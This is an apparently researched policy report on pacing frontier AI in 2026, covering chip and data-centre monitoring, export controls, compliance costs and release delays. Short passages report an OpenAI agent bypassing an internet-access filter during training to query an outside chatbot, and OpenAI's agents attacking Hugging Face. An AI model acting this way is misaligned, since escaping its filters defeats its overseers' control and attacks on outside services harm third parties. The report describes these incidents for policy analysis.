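On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and two of its co-founders. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that the total was 1,224 a day later and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

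The letter calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says that the world currently lacks such tools (Fortune, 2026) and that they are needed because society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (Reece, 2026).

The letter asks for the means to impose a restriction and leaves the restriction itself for later, so the three questions have no answers yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, it does not call for a stop or a pause. Tools that can measure and limit training could enforce a growth limit, a licence or a ban, which helps explain why so many people could sign. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's earlier open letter, which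 had more than 50,000 signatures according to the AI Safety Newsletter, supported a moratorium on superintelligence.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". WLRN reports that he urged slower capability development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. The news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), lists three steps in the essay: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised to match it.

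None of the three steps is a ban on superintelligence or a halt to training. Placing evaluators inside a company is close to an audit, and a developer can accept them today. Coordination on pace could become a growth limit or a cap, depending on what the companies agreed. An agreement between competitors might also raise antitrust questions, which is one reason to involve the government.

In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws make a similar request. They call on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities. However, there is no agreed way to measure when that has happened. The framework would also be voluntary, so a company that fell behind its rivals could leave.

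## Checking compliance through chips, data centres and cloud providers

Suppose the imagined developer starts its 3×10^26 FLOP training run without telling anyone. To apply any rule to that run, from a reporting duty to a ban, the government must find out about it some other way. It could check the company's internal records, cloud providers' bills, the locations of large data centres and chip sales records, or send inspectors.

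### Why large runs are visible

Outsiders cannot see a training run's operations, but they can see the machines that perform them. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4×10^14 FLOP/s, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100:

100,000 × 4×10^14 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day

10^26 ÷ (3.5×10^24) ≈ 29 days

The same cluster would need about 47 days to reach 10^26 at the lower utilisation assumed in the earlier 140-day estimate. The table repeats the calculation for smaller clusters at the higher utilisation. Its power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's rough equivalence of 10 megawatts (MW) to 10,000 H100s.

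| Chips | Power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years |

A model that took eight years to train would be obsolete before it was finished, so a frontier developer needs a very large cluster to finish in time. The cluster needs a large grid connection, cooling equipment and building permits, all of which involve outsiders.

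A law can therefore use cluster speed as a second threshold. Checking a run's total compute requires knowing what the operator did for weeks or months, but peak speed depends only on the number and type of chips, so an official can calculate it before training starts. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^20 FLOP/s as an example from regulatory proposals. A cluster with that peak speed would also pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days if it ran at 40% of its peak. Memory speed and the connections between chips also affect what a cluster can train, but Al Ramiah and colleagues think these are too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

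Because a speed threshold also covers data centres used only to answer users' questions, it is a poor trigger for requiring safety tests on a model, though a sensible one for registering a site.

The government has good reason to find a training run before it ends. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on only a few. Training also leaves many copies of the parameters on different machines, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, but these problems also matter to a regulator that only wants models tested before release.

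### What developers and cloud providers know

The developer has the best evidence. Its logs show which chips it used and for how long, so an auditor can add up the operations and compare the total with what the company declared. The auditor can also rerun part of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. These checks can expose a false declaration, but they cannot reveal a run the company left out of its records. Auditors can inspect logs today, but methods for rerunning work on this scale still need development. Employees can also provide evidence, so the FRONTIER Act's limited provision for whistleblowers is a weakness here too.

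If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills are a separate record of the training run. But the bills do not show whether the chips were training a model or running one, and the provider cannot see what the developer rents elsewhere. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report on it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive regular, anonymised usage reports. In one version, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns only that it is in use. The scheme is still a proposal, and the reporting duties Belfield expected it to build on ended when President Biden's order did.

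### Registers of large data centres

A register would list each large site with its owner, power supply and number of chips. Officials could use it to work out where a large run could take place, but not whether one had.

Some facilities that hold AI chips can be found without legal powers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to build a public catalogue of facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for sites large enough to confirm from public sources. A government could locate a much larger share by requiring owners to declare their sites and checking the declarations against electricity records.

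Epoch AI traced many more chips to their owners, 15.7 million or 78%. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, which leaves 3.36 million with smaller companies or unknown owners. The 100,000-chip cluster above would need only 3% of that remainder, so a small gap in the records could hide a cluster of that size.

Satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A 10 MW facility takes more than nine months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the main American threshold, so satellites are a reasonable way to check compliance with it. They are a weaker check on the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a facility of that size can reach in a month.

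Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: watching declared sites, tracking new chips and finding undeclared sites. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, they expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Yet the eight treaty proposals they reviewed pay more attention to watching declared sites. Their assessment covers only technical feasibility, so legal and commercial obstacles could make any of the tasks harder.

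### Chip sales and location checks

New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Officials could therefore record every new AI chip at a handful of factories.

Even an accurate sales record may not show who is using the chips, because the buyer can rent them to someone else. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, a practice that seemed lawful at the time.

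Location checks can at least show that a chip is where its owner says it is. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers that specialise in renting out AI chips to install software that can track processors for US government audits. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia and other companies had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

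Barnett wants a stronger version for the next generation of chips, which would work only if their location were verified. That would need tamper-resistant hardware, whereas Nvidia's software is ready for customers now. A regulator could not use either to determine whether a chip in a declared data centre is training a model above the threshold.

### Inspection

Inspectors can count the chips at a site, examine its logs and compare both with its usage reports. Between visits, they can monitor the site with cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspection gives the most direct evidence of what a cluster is doing, but only at sites that inspectors know about and can enter, which makes military data centres difficult to cover.

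International inspectors have checked compliance at chemical plants and at American and Soviet nuclear sites for decades. The newer problem is telling training from inference without seeing a company's secrets. Barnett reports that monitoring devices for this purpose must advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and be able to withstand attacks by governments. If nobody trusted the devices, inspectors could demand to see everything the chips ran. As a last resort, a regulator could switch the chips off, but that would also stop the useful services running on them, so a regulator enforcing a standard would rarely want to do this.

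### Export controls that could supply the tools

The newest American rules on chips and rented computing power are export controls, meant to keep computing power from China and other countries of concern. Although they do not require developers to make models safer, they make companies keep records and check customers in ways that a safety regulator could copy.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule on rented computing power, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts providing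 such access after it has received the chips also needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

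American law therefore already has a cluster-speed threshold, but it is far too low to identify frontier training. At the speed used above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A safety regulator could use the same unit with a threshold about 130 times higher, near 10^20 FLOP/s.

The customer checks would also be useful for a safety rule. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the centre does not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that using remote access to train models for the restricted companies also requires a licence. The rule exempts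 commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. A safety rule could have providers ask every customer above a certain size whether it plans a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

The rule may not survive in its present form, because the department's past advice on cloud services weakens the case for it, just as it weakened the case for Lutnick's June letter. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access. That history would help anyone who challenged the rule in court.

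Congress may soon strengthen the department's position. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to put three export-control bills into the defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to the unnamed sources in Eastland's report. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of 4 December it had not passed this one or released the final text.

- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
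- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most advanced chips to China and restrict remote access to them. Eastland reports that the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as permanent.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. This might also help to keep production in a few places, where officials can track it.

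*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the department a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several kinds of check, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that the audits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. This is a fair criticism of the March text, though the final bill may differ.

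The Chip Security Act has a larger gap as a tool for enforcing a domestic safety standard, because it covers chips sent abroad and most AI chips are in American data centres. Congress would have to extend the tracking to chips sold at home before the Act could help find an undeclared training run in Texas.

### Cheaper training and training at many sites

Better algorithms make every physical check harder, because a smaller cluster can produce the same model. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from a threefold gain each year, the figure used earlier, to a 60-fold gain. Training the same model would take a tenth of the chips after about two years at the low end, and after less than seven months at the high end. The range is too wide to say when satellites and sales records will stop being useful, but Barnett considers the trend almost impossible to reverse.

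Distributed training spreads one run over several sites. The run's total compute is unchanged, so the legal threshold still applies, but no single site looks large enough for a frontier run, and each cloud provider may be billing for only part of the run. Both leading AI companies and smaller groups are publishing research on how to make distributed training efficient.

Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could also look for unusual data traffic, or intelligence agencies could search for training runs split across sites. Lowering the threshold would bring in more small businesses, and watching traffic would be intrusive and might not catch a skilled adversary. For companies that keep honest records, it would be simpler to count their sites together. The Commerce rule already does this for "linked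 data centers", which share resources and work as a unit. A regulator that received reports from several cloud providers could likewise add up one customer's use across them.

Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify when restraint will become impossible. His recommendations include tracking chips, funding research on monitoring and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, none of which would stop a training run. But he also writes that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. Supporters of a standard may find it useful to have the means to halt AI if needed, while opponents of a ban may see that as a reason to resist the tracking.

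### Domestic standards and international caps

A regulator enforcing a domestic standard can demand documents, question employees and fine the company. International caps, such as those in the treaty proposals, also have to work when a government itself breaks the rule.

| | Domestic standard | International cap |
|---|---|---|
| Possible violator | A company | A company or a state |
| Main evidence | Company records, cloud bills, audits | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence |
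| Sites to check | Those of the few companies able to train frontier models | Every site large enough to break the cap, including military ones |
| Effect of missing one run | Serious, but the model may come to light when the company sells it | Possibly enough to make other states abandon the treaty |
| Readiness | Mostly existing methods | Several methods still at the prototype stage |

Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not directly apply to rules based on legal liability or on reports from companies' safety frameworks. For such rules, a government could start with a register of large data centres, reports from cloud providers about very large customers and occasional audits of the logs. Models kept in-house are the hardest case, since they may never appear on the market. With a register, the regulator would at least know which companies had enough chips to train one.

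A cap needs much more. Barnett would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or easier to train at many sites, so that the cap would not have to fall as fast. Inspectors might interview researchers about their work. Barnett points to the START nuclear treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but doubts that today's leaders would accept them for AI.

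### Advanced chips in return for joining

Belfield proposes four institutions to make companies and countries want oversight, with access to chips as the main incentive in each. They are domestic regulation of frontier AI, an international agency to check that regulation, an agreement on trade in advanced chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models.

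A company would have to accept domestic oversight before it could gather enough chips for a frontier run, and a state could import advanced chips only if the international agency had certified its domestic rules. The chip agreement would start with a registry and a unique number for each chip, then add records of every change of owner, random audits and security features in the chips.

Under this arrangement, the buyer has to show that it complies, so officials have fewer evaders to look for. Belfield notes that each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few supplier countries could therefore enforce the agreement without waiting for the rest. He acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large clusters. The agreement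 would also have less influence over a country that made its own chips or had already bought enough of them.

Suppliers would also have to keep their terms stable. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues. By December, Nvidia had halted shipments of the most advanced chips it could still sell to China, and congressional leaders had agreed to tighten the law. A government asked to admit inspectors in return for chips would want assurance that the next administration in Washington could not cut off the supply.

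## Whether mandatory standards slow useful AI development

Opponents of mandatory standards argue that rules use up money and time that developers could have spent on better models, so people get the benefits of AI later. The argument has five premises:

1. Complying with standards is expensive.
2. Standards delay the release of models.
3. They shut out new companies and the developers of open-weight models.
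4. They hand the lead in AI to China.
5. What they slow is mostly useful.

Any one of the first four could do serious damage on its own. But every version of the argument depends on the fifth, because the rules are meant to slow down dangerous models.

### What compliance costs

No frontier developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, so the available figures are estimates. The most detailed one for large models is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. It covers the cost of a five-person team testing each model for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and technical documentation with a quality management system. The estimate uses San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to about €425,000 and assumes that testing takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in training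 compute.

| Training compute | Total investment in the model | Internal testing | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality system | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | 0.07% |

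The true share is probably higher. The Future Society divided the cost by the full price of the chips, although a developer can use the same chips for several models. Dividing instead by the middle rental price used earlier, about $250 million for 10^26 operations, gives roughly 0.6%. The estimate also leaves out the cost of making a model safer after a bad test result. It was based on a European Parliament draft, which The Future Society considered the strictest version then under discussion, rather than on the final Act. The Future Society was not neutral, since it used its figures to recommend stricter rules, but it published its assumptions, so anyone can redo the calculation with different ones.

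The EU's code of practice gives no figure of its own. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, the code says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats much higher estimates, in which complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the compliance cost for a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that. These figures are for AI systems, such as a product that screens job applicants, and the percentages do not carry over to frontier models. A bill of €400,000 is 17% of a project that costs €2.4 million, but less than 0.2% of a training run that costs $250 million.

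The published estimates for SB 53 mostly concern the state's own budget. A fiscal analysis by the California Legislature called the cost of enforcing the bill's whistleblower rules "unknown but potentially significant".

The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on training runs would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divided that among 15 companies, the most the department expected to cover, and got 333 hours each. Industry groups told the department that the estimate was far too low. Rinehart then prompted three language models to answer as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The method is weak, and he calls the results "heroic", but even 1,140 hours would cost only about $115,000 at the lawyers' wage in a Californian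 study he cites. The highest figure he reports is $815,500 a year, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company.

Official estimates of paperwork can be too low or too high. Rinehart notes that when the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The department's figure therefore deserves little trust, but it would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds to matter to a company that trains frontier models.

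Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that audits cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the low end and several million dollars a year at the more demanding assurance levels.

Suppose a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier pays $600,000 for its yearly compliance audit, $5 million a year for its independent verification organization (IVO), and $450,000 each for 30 specialists to run tests and write reports. Compliance would then cost about $19 million a year. The tier begins at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so three years of compliance would cost about 0.6% of that minimum. At $1 billion, where the middle tier begins, the same cost would be about 6%. Companies there do not need an IVO, so they should pay less, but compliance could start to be a burden at that level.

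The percentages look similar for a single model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of individual frontier training programmes in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. If the whole $20 million compliance cost fell on one model in that projected range, it would add between 0.7% and 2% to the model's cost.

### Scarce auditors and trade secrets

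Companies and regulators may run short of qualified auditors before they run short of money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its safety framework, and none rates highly on all five criteria. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and keep secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths, and they are small. An accounting firm could hire an evaluator as a subcontractor, but that would complicate the contracts and make it less clear who is responsible for the result. If Congress required audits before enough qualified firms existed, developers might have to wait for an auditor. A developer can shorten the external review by doing an internal one first and fixing the problems it finds.

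Companies also worry that audits will expose their secrets. An auditor who can only send questions to a model may still learn enough to imitate it, and one who can see its inner workings learns much more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much auditors need that access. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each network's size, how many questions it could ask, and how much of a model's internals it could see.

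Whether auditors needed access to a model's internals depended on the task. More questions and more computing power helped more than internal access when auditors estimated how differently 1,650 small models treated two groups of people. Internal access was decisive when they had to detect a developer passing off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Some internal access was also crucial for spotting lies by four open-weight language models, but seeing more layers added little. A company could therefore keep its internals private in some audits by paying for more questions and computing power, but this works badly when the auditor has to check whether the company is cheating. None of the experiments involved a frontier model or a catastrophic risk.

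The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a light review. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They investigated seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that was not public. The review put very little burden on OpenAI, but a regulator would need more access to reach a conclusion that the company disputed.

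### The $600 billion estimate

The largest estimate in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates how much the federal government would gain between 2026 and 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws.

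About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper procurement. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. It assumes that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive, that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, and that contractors would pass on the resulting 3% saving.

The other $561 billion is extra federal tax revenue. CCIA starts with a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That increase would be about $660 billion in 2035. CCIA then multiplies the extra GDP in each year by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects in tax.

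CCIA credits all of this gain to preemption, which would be right only if AI added nothing to GDP while states kept their laws. Yet CCIA itself claims only that state laws would delay "most" of the benefits beyond the ten years. If preemption raised AI's effect on the whole economy by 20%, the figure CCIA uses for adoption by contractors, it would account for a sixth of the projected gain, or about $94 billion in tax. Another estimate by Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, put the total at up to $269 billion, less than half of the $600 billion. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the larger figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

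The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. CCIA counts 131 enacted in 2025, using a list last updated on 10 July of that year. The count includes none of the three state laws closest to the FRONTIER Act, because California enacted SB 53 after that date and the New York and Illinois frontier laws came later. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar argument, reporting that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. But a law that applies only above 10^26 operations imposes no requirements on a small accounting firm that uses a chatbot.

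CCIA objects to conflicting rules, which a single federal standard could fix just as well as having no standards would. Its objection does apply to having three state frontier laws and a federal one that all require slightly different reports. Bommasani and colleagues also say that harmonising rules across jurisdictions is critical to keeping developers' burdens down.

### Models that reach Europe late

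European users sometimes wait longer for new models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) compared the arrival of 375 large language model releases in the United States, the EU and the UK between June 2018 and May 2026. According to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, a Croatian news report on the study, companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late.

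Regulation was the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the dataset (82%). This is good evidence for the second premise in general, but the rules were mostly about data protection, as the headline of Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) shows. Models that handled images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models.

Britain is a useful comparison because it inherited its data protection law from the EU. GovAI's researchers attribute the larger delays in the EU to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to training and releasing language models. A frontier standard could cause similar delays if the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security took a year to tell developers what counted as a substantial modification.

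The study cannot settle what effect the AI Act has. Its data cover the first nine months in which the Act's duties applied to general-purpose models, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict their sale. Companies might respond by launching later in Europe, but GovAI would need to repeat its comparison with data from 2027 to find out.

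The start date of a mandatory standard can also speed up releases. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes critics who expect companies to rush high-risk systems onto the market before the postponed rules begin, because earlier systems will be exempt unless significantly altered. Developers of general-purpose models had a similar but weaker incentive, because models already on the market in August 2025 got two extra years to comply.

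### How much progress a delay costs

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmark tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. A developer that holds a finished model back for a while gives up this much of the trend:

| Delay | Length | Points on the index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 | 14 days | 0.6 |
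| Government suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | 18 days | 0.7 |
| A 30-day wait before release | 30 days | 1.25 |
| A 90-day licence review | 90 days | 3.7 |

If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of that gap.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the EU code makes every developer wait 30 days. A company that finishes its tests during training can publish its report and release the model the same day. So 30 days is a high estimate of the delay from a mandatory standard, and is closer to the delay a licence or the voluntary federal review would involve.

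OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily paused some of their work for about as long. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

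A longer pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Within days, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It gave no end date and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

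The August pauses did not visibly slow the index's rise. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI scored it at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend. But this is only one model, and OpenAI had probably done most of its training before the pauses began, so any effect would show up in its successor.

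A wait before release does less harm than a wait before training. If the company works on its next model during the wait, every release slips by the same 30 days, but the yearly rate of improvement doesn't change. But suppose each model takes six months to build and the company cannot start the next until officials have spent a month reviewing the last. Every cycle then takes seven months, and the index rises by about 13 points a year instead of 15, so the gap from the original trend widens every year. A licence to train could have this effect, but the House bill's audits and reports should not.

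Delay can easily cost more than paperwork. A 30-day wait costs society about $16 million to $164 million per model, under the assumptions used earlier for licence reviews. A regulator that wanted to limit the burden should therefore focus more on answering questions quickly than on shortening its forms.

### Size thresholds in France and data protection in the EU

Economists have measured how rules affect firms in other industries, and some of the results are bad for regulation.

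Many French labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, and an unusual number of firms stop growing just below that size. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to model the economy with and without these laws. They estimated that the laws cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Given how slowly French wages adjust, they put the cost to the country at 3.4% of GDP. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), found that firms just below the threshold are less likely to innovate, and estimated that the laws reduce innovation in France by about 5.4%.

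A compute threshold could tempt developers in the same way. A company that planned a run of 1.05×10^26 FLOP might cut it by 5% to avoid the law. This would do little harm, since the model would be almost as good. The developer of the 3×10^26 FLOP model would have to give up two-thirds of a run costing about $760 million to save a few million dollars, which would not be worth it. The French laws were so costly because thousands of firms were near the threshold and the duties added to the cost of every worker. Only a few companies can afford a frontier run, so the French figures of 3.4% and 5.4% do not apply to a compute threshold.

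The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, had a large effect on small companies. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after that date. It found that, relative to the American trend, the EU had 17.6% fewer deals a week and 39.6% less money in the average deal. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones.

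Some of the apps that left presumably collected data they should not have had, but a drop that large must have included useful ones. The lesson for frontier AI is mostly about scope. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a programmer with one app, whereas the upper tiers of the House bill start at $1 billion in spending.

Another effect of the GDPR is a better guide to AI regulation. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Websites tended to drop the smaller ones. Business customers might likewise prefer an AI developer whose precautions a licensed IVO has approved. A smaller company that is not required to hire an IVO would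 then lose sales even if it followed the law. Published risk reports could instead help a small developer by letting it show that its model is as safe as a better-known company's. Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency helps competition, but no study has measured either effect for frontier models.

The history of drug regulation suggests that licensing may slow development. In 1962, the United States began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though critics replied that the number had started to fall before the law. Either way, the evidence is about approval before sale, which a mandatory standard does not require.

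### New companies and open-weight developers

*SB 53 FAQs* answers the claim that frontier rules shut out start-ups by noting that an early-stage start-up could not afford a training run large enough to fall under the law. A run at the law's threshold of 10^26 operations costs in the high tens of millions of dollars.

The reply is weaker in two cases. Cheaper compute will eventually bring smaller companies above a fixed threshold, and the House bill may cover a start-up that only fine-tunes a large open-weight model.

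Developers of open-weight models have a stronger objection than cost, because a rule that limits risk could lead regulators to approve a closed model and reject an open one with the same abilities. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can meet a demanding standard by blocking dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse and cutting off offenders. Once anyone can download a model, users can remove its filters and nobody can monitor how they use it.

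The standard would be fair in that case, because the open model is more dangerous in the wrong hands. But the public would lose benefits that closed models cannot fully replace, such as outside researchers being able to study a model's internals, as Goyal and colleagues did with four open-weight models, and small companies being able to run a model without paying its developer. The standard could reduce this loss by accepting precautions that still work after a model is downloaded, such as removing dangerous biology information from the training data, and by not restricting open models when tests show no serious risk.

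A related worry is that standards would hold back the leading closed models while unregulated open ones caught up. A 30-day wait would shorten a four-month lead by a month at most. The loss would probably be smaller, because developers of open models learn from the closed ones, partly by training on their answers, and would also have to wait for the next release.

### The race with China

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In September 2026, Xiaomi claimed that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro led open-weight models, ahead of two other Chinese models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Some argue that if American rules slowed American companies by a month, Chinese companies would be a month closer to overtaking them.

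China regulates its own companies, however. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government. Rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reported that two of the country's largest technology companies would withdraw a feature in response.

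The New York State Senate's opinion article *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has still kept catching up. This shows that binding rules don't necessarily stop a country from competing, but China might have caught up faster without them.

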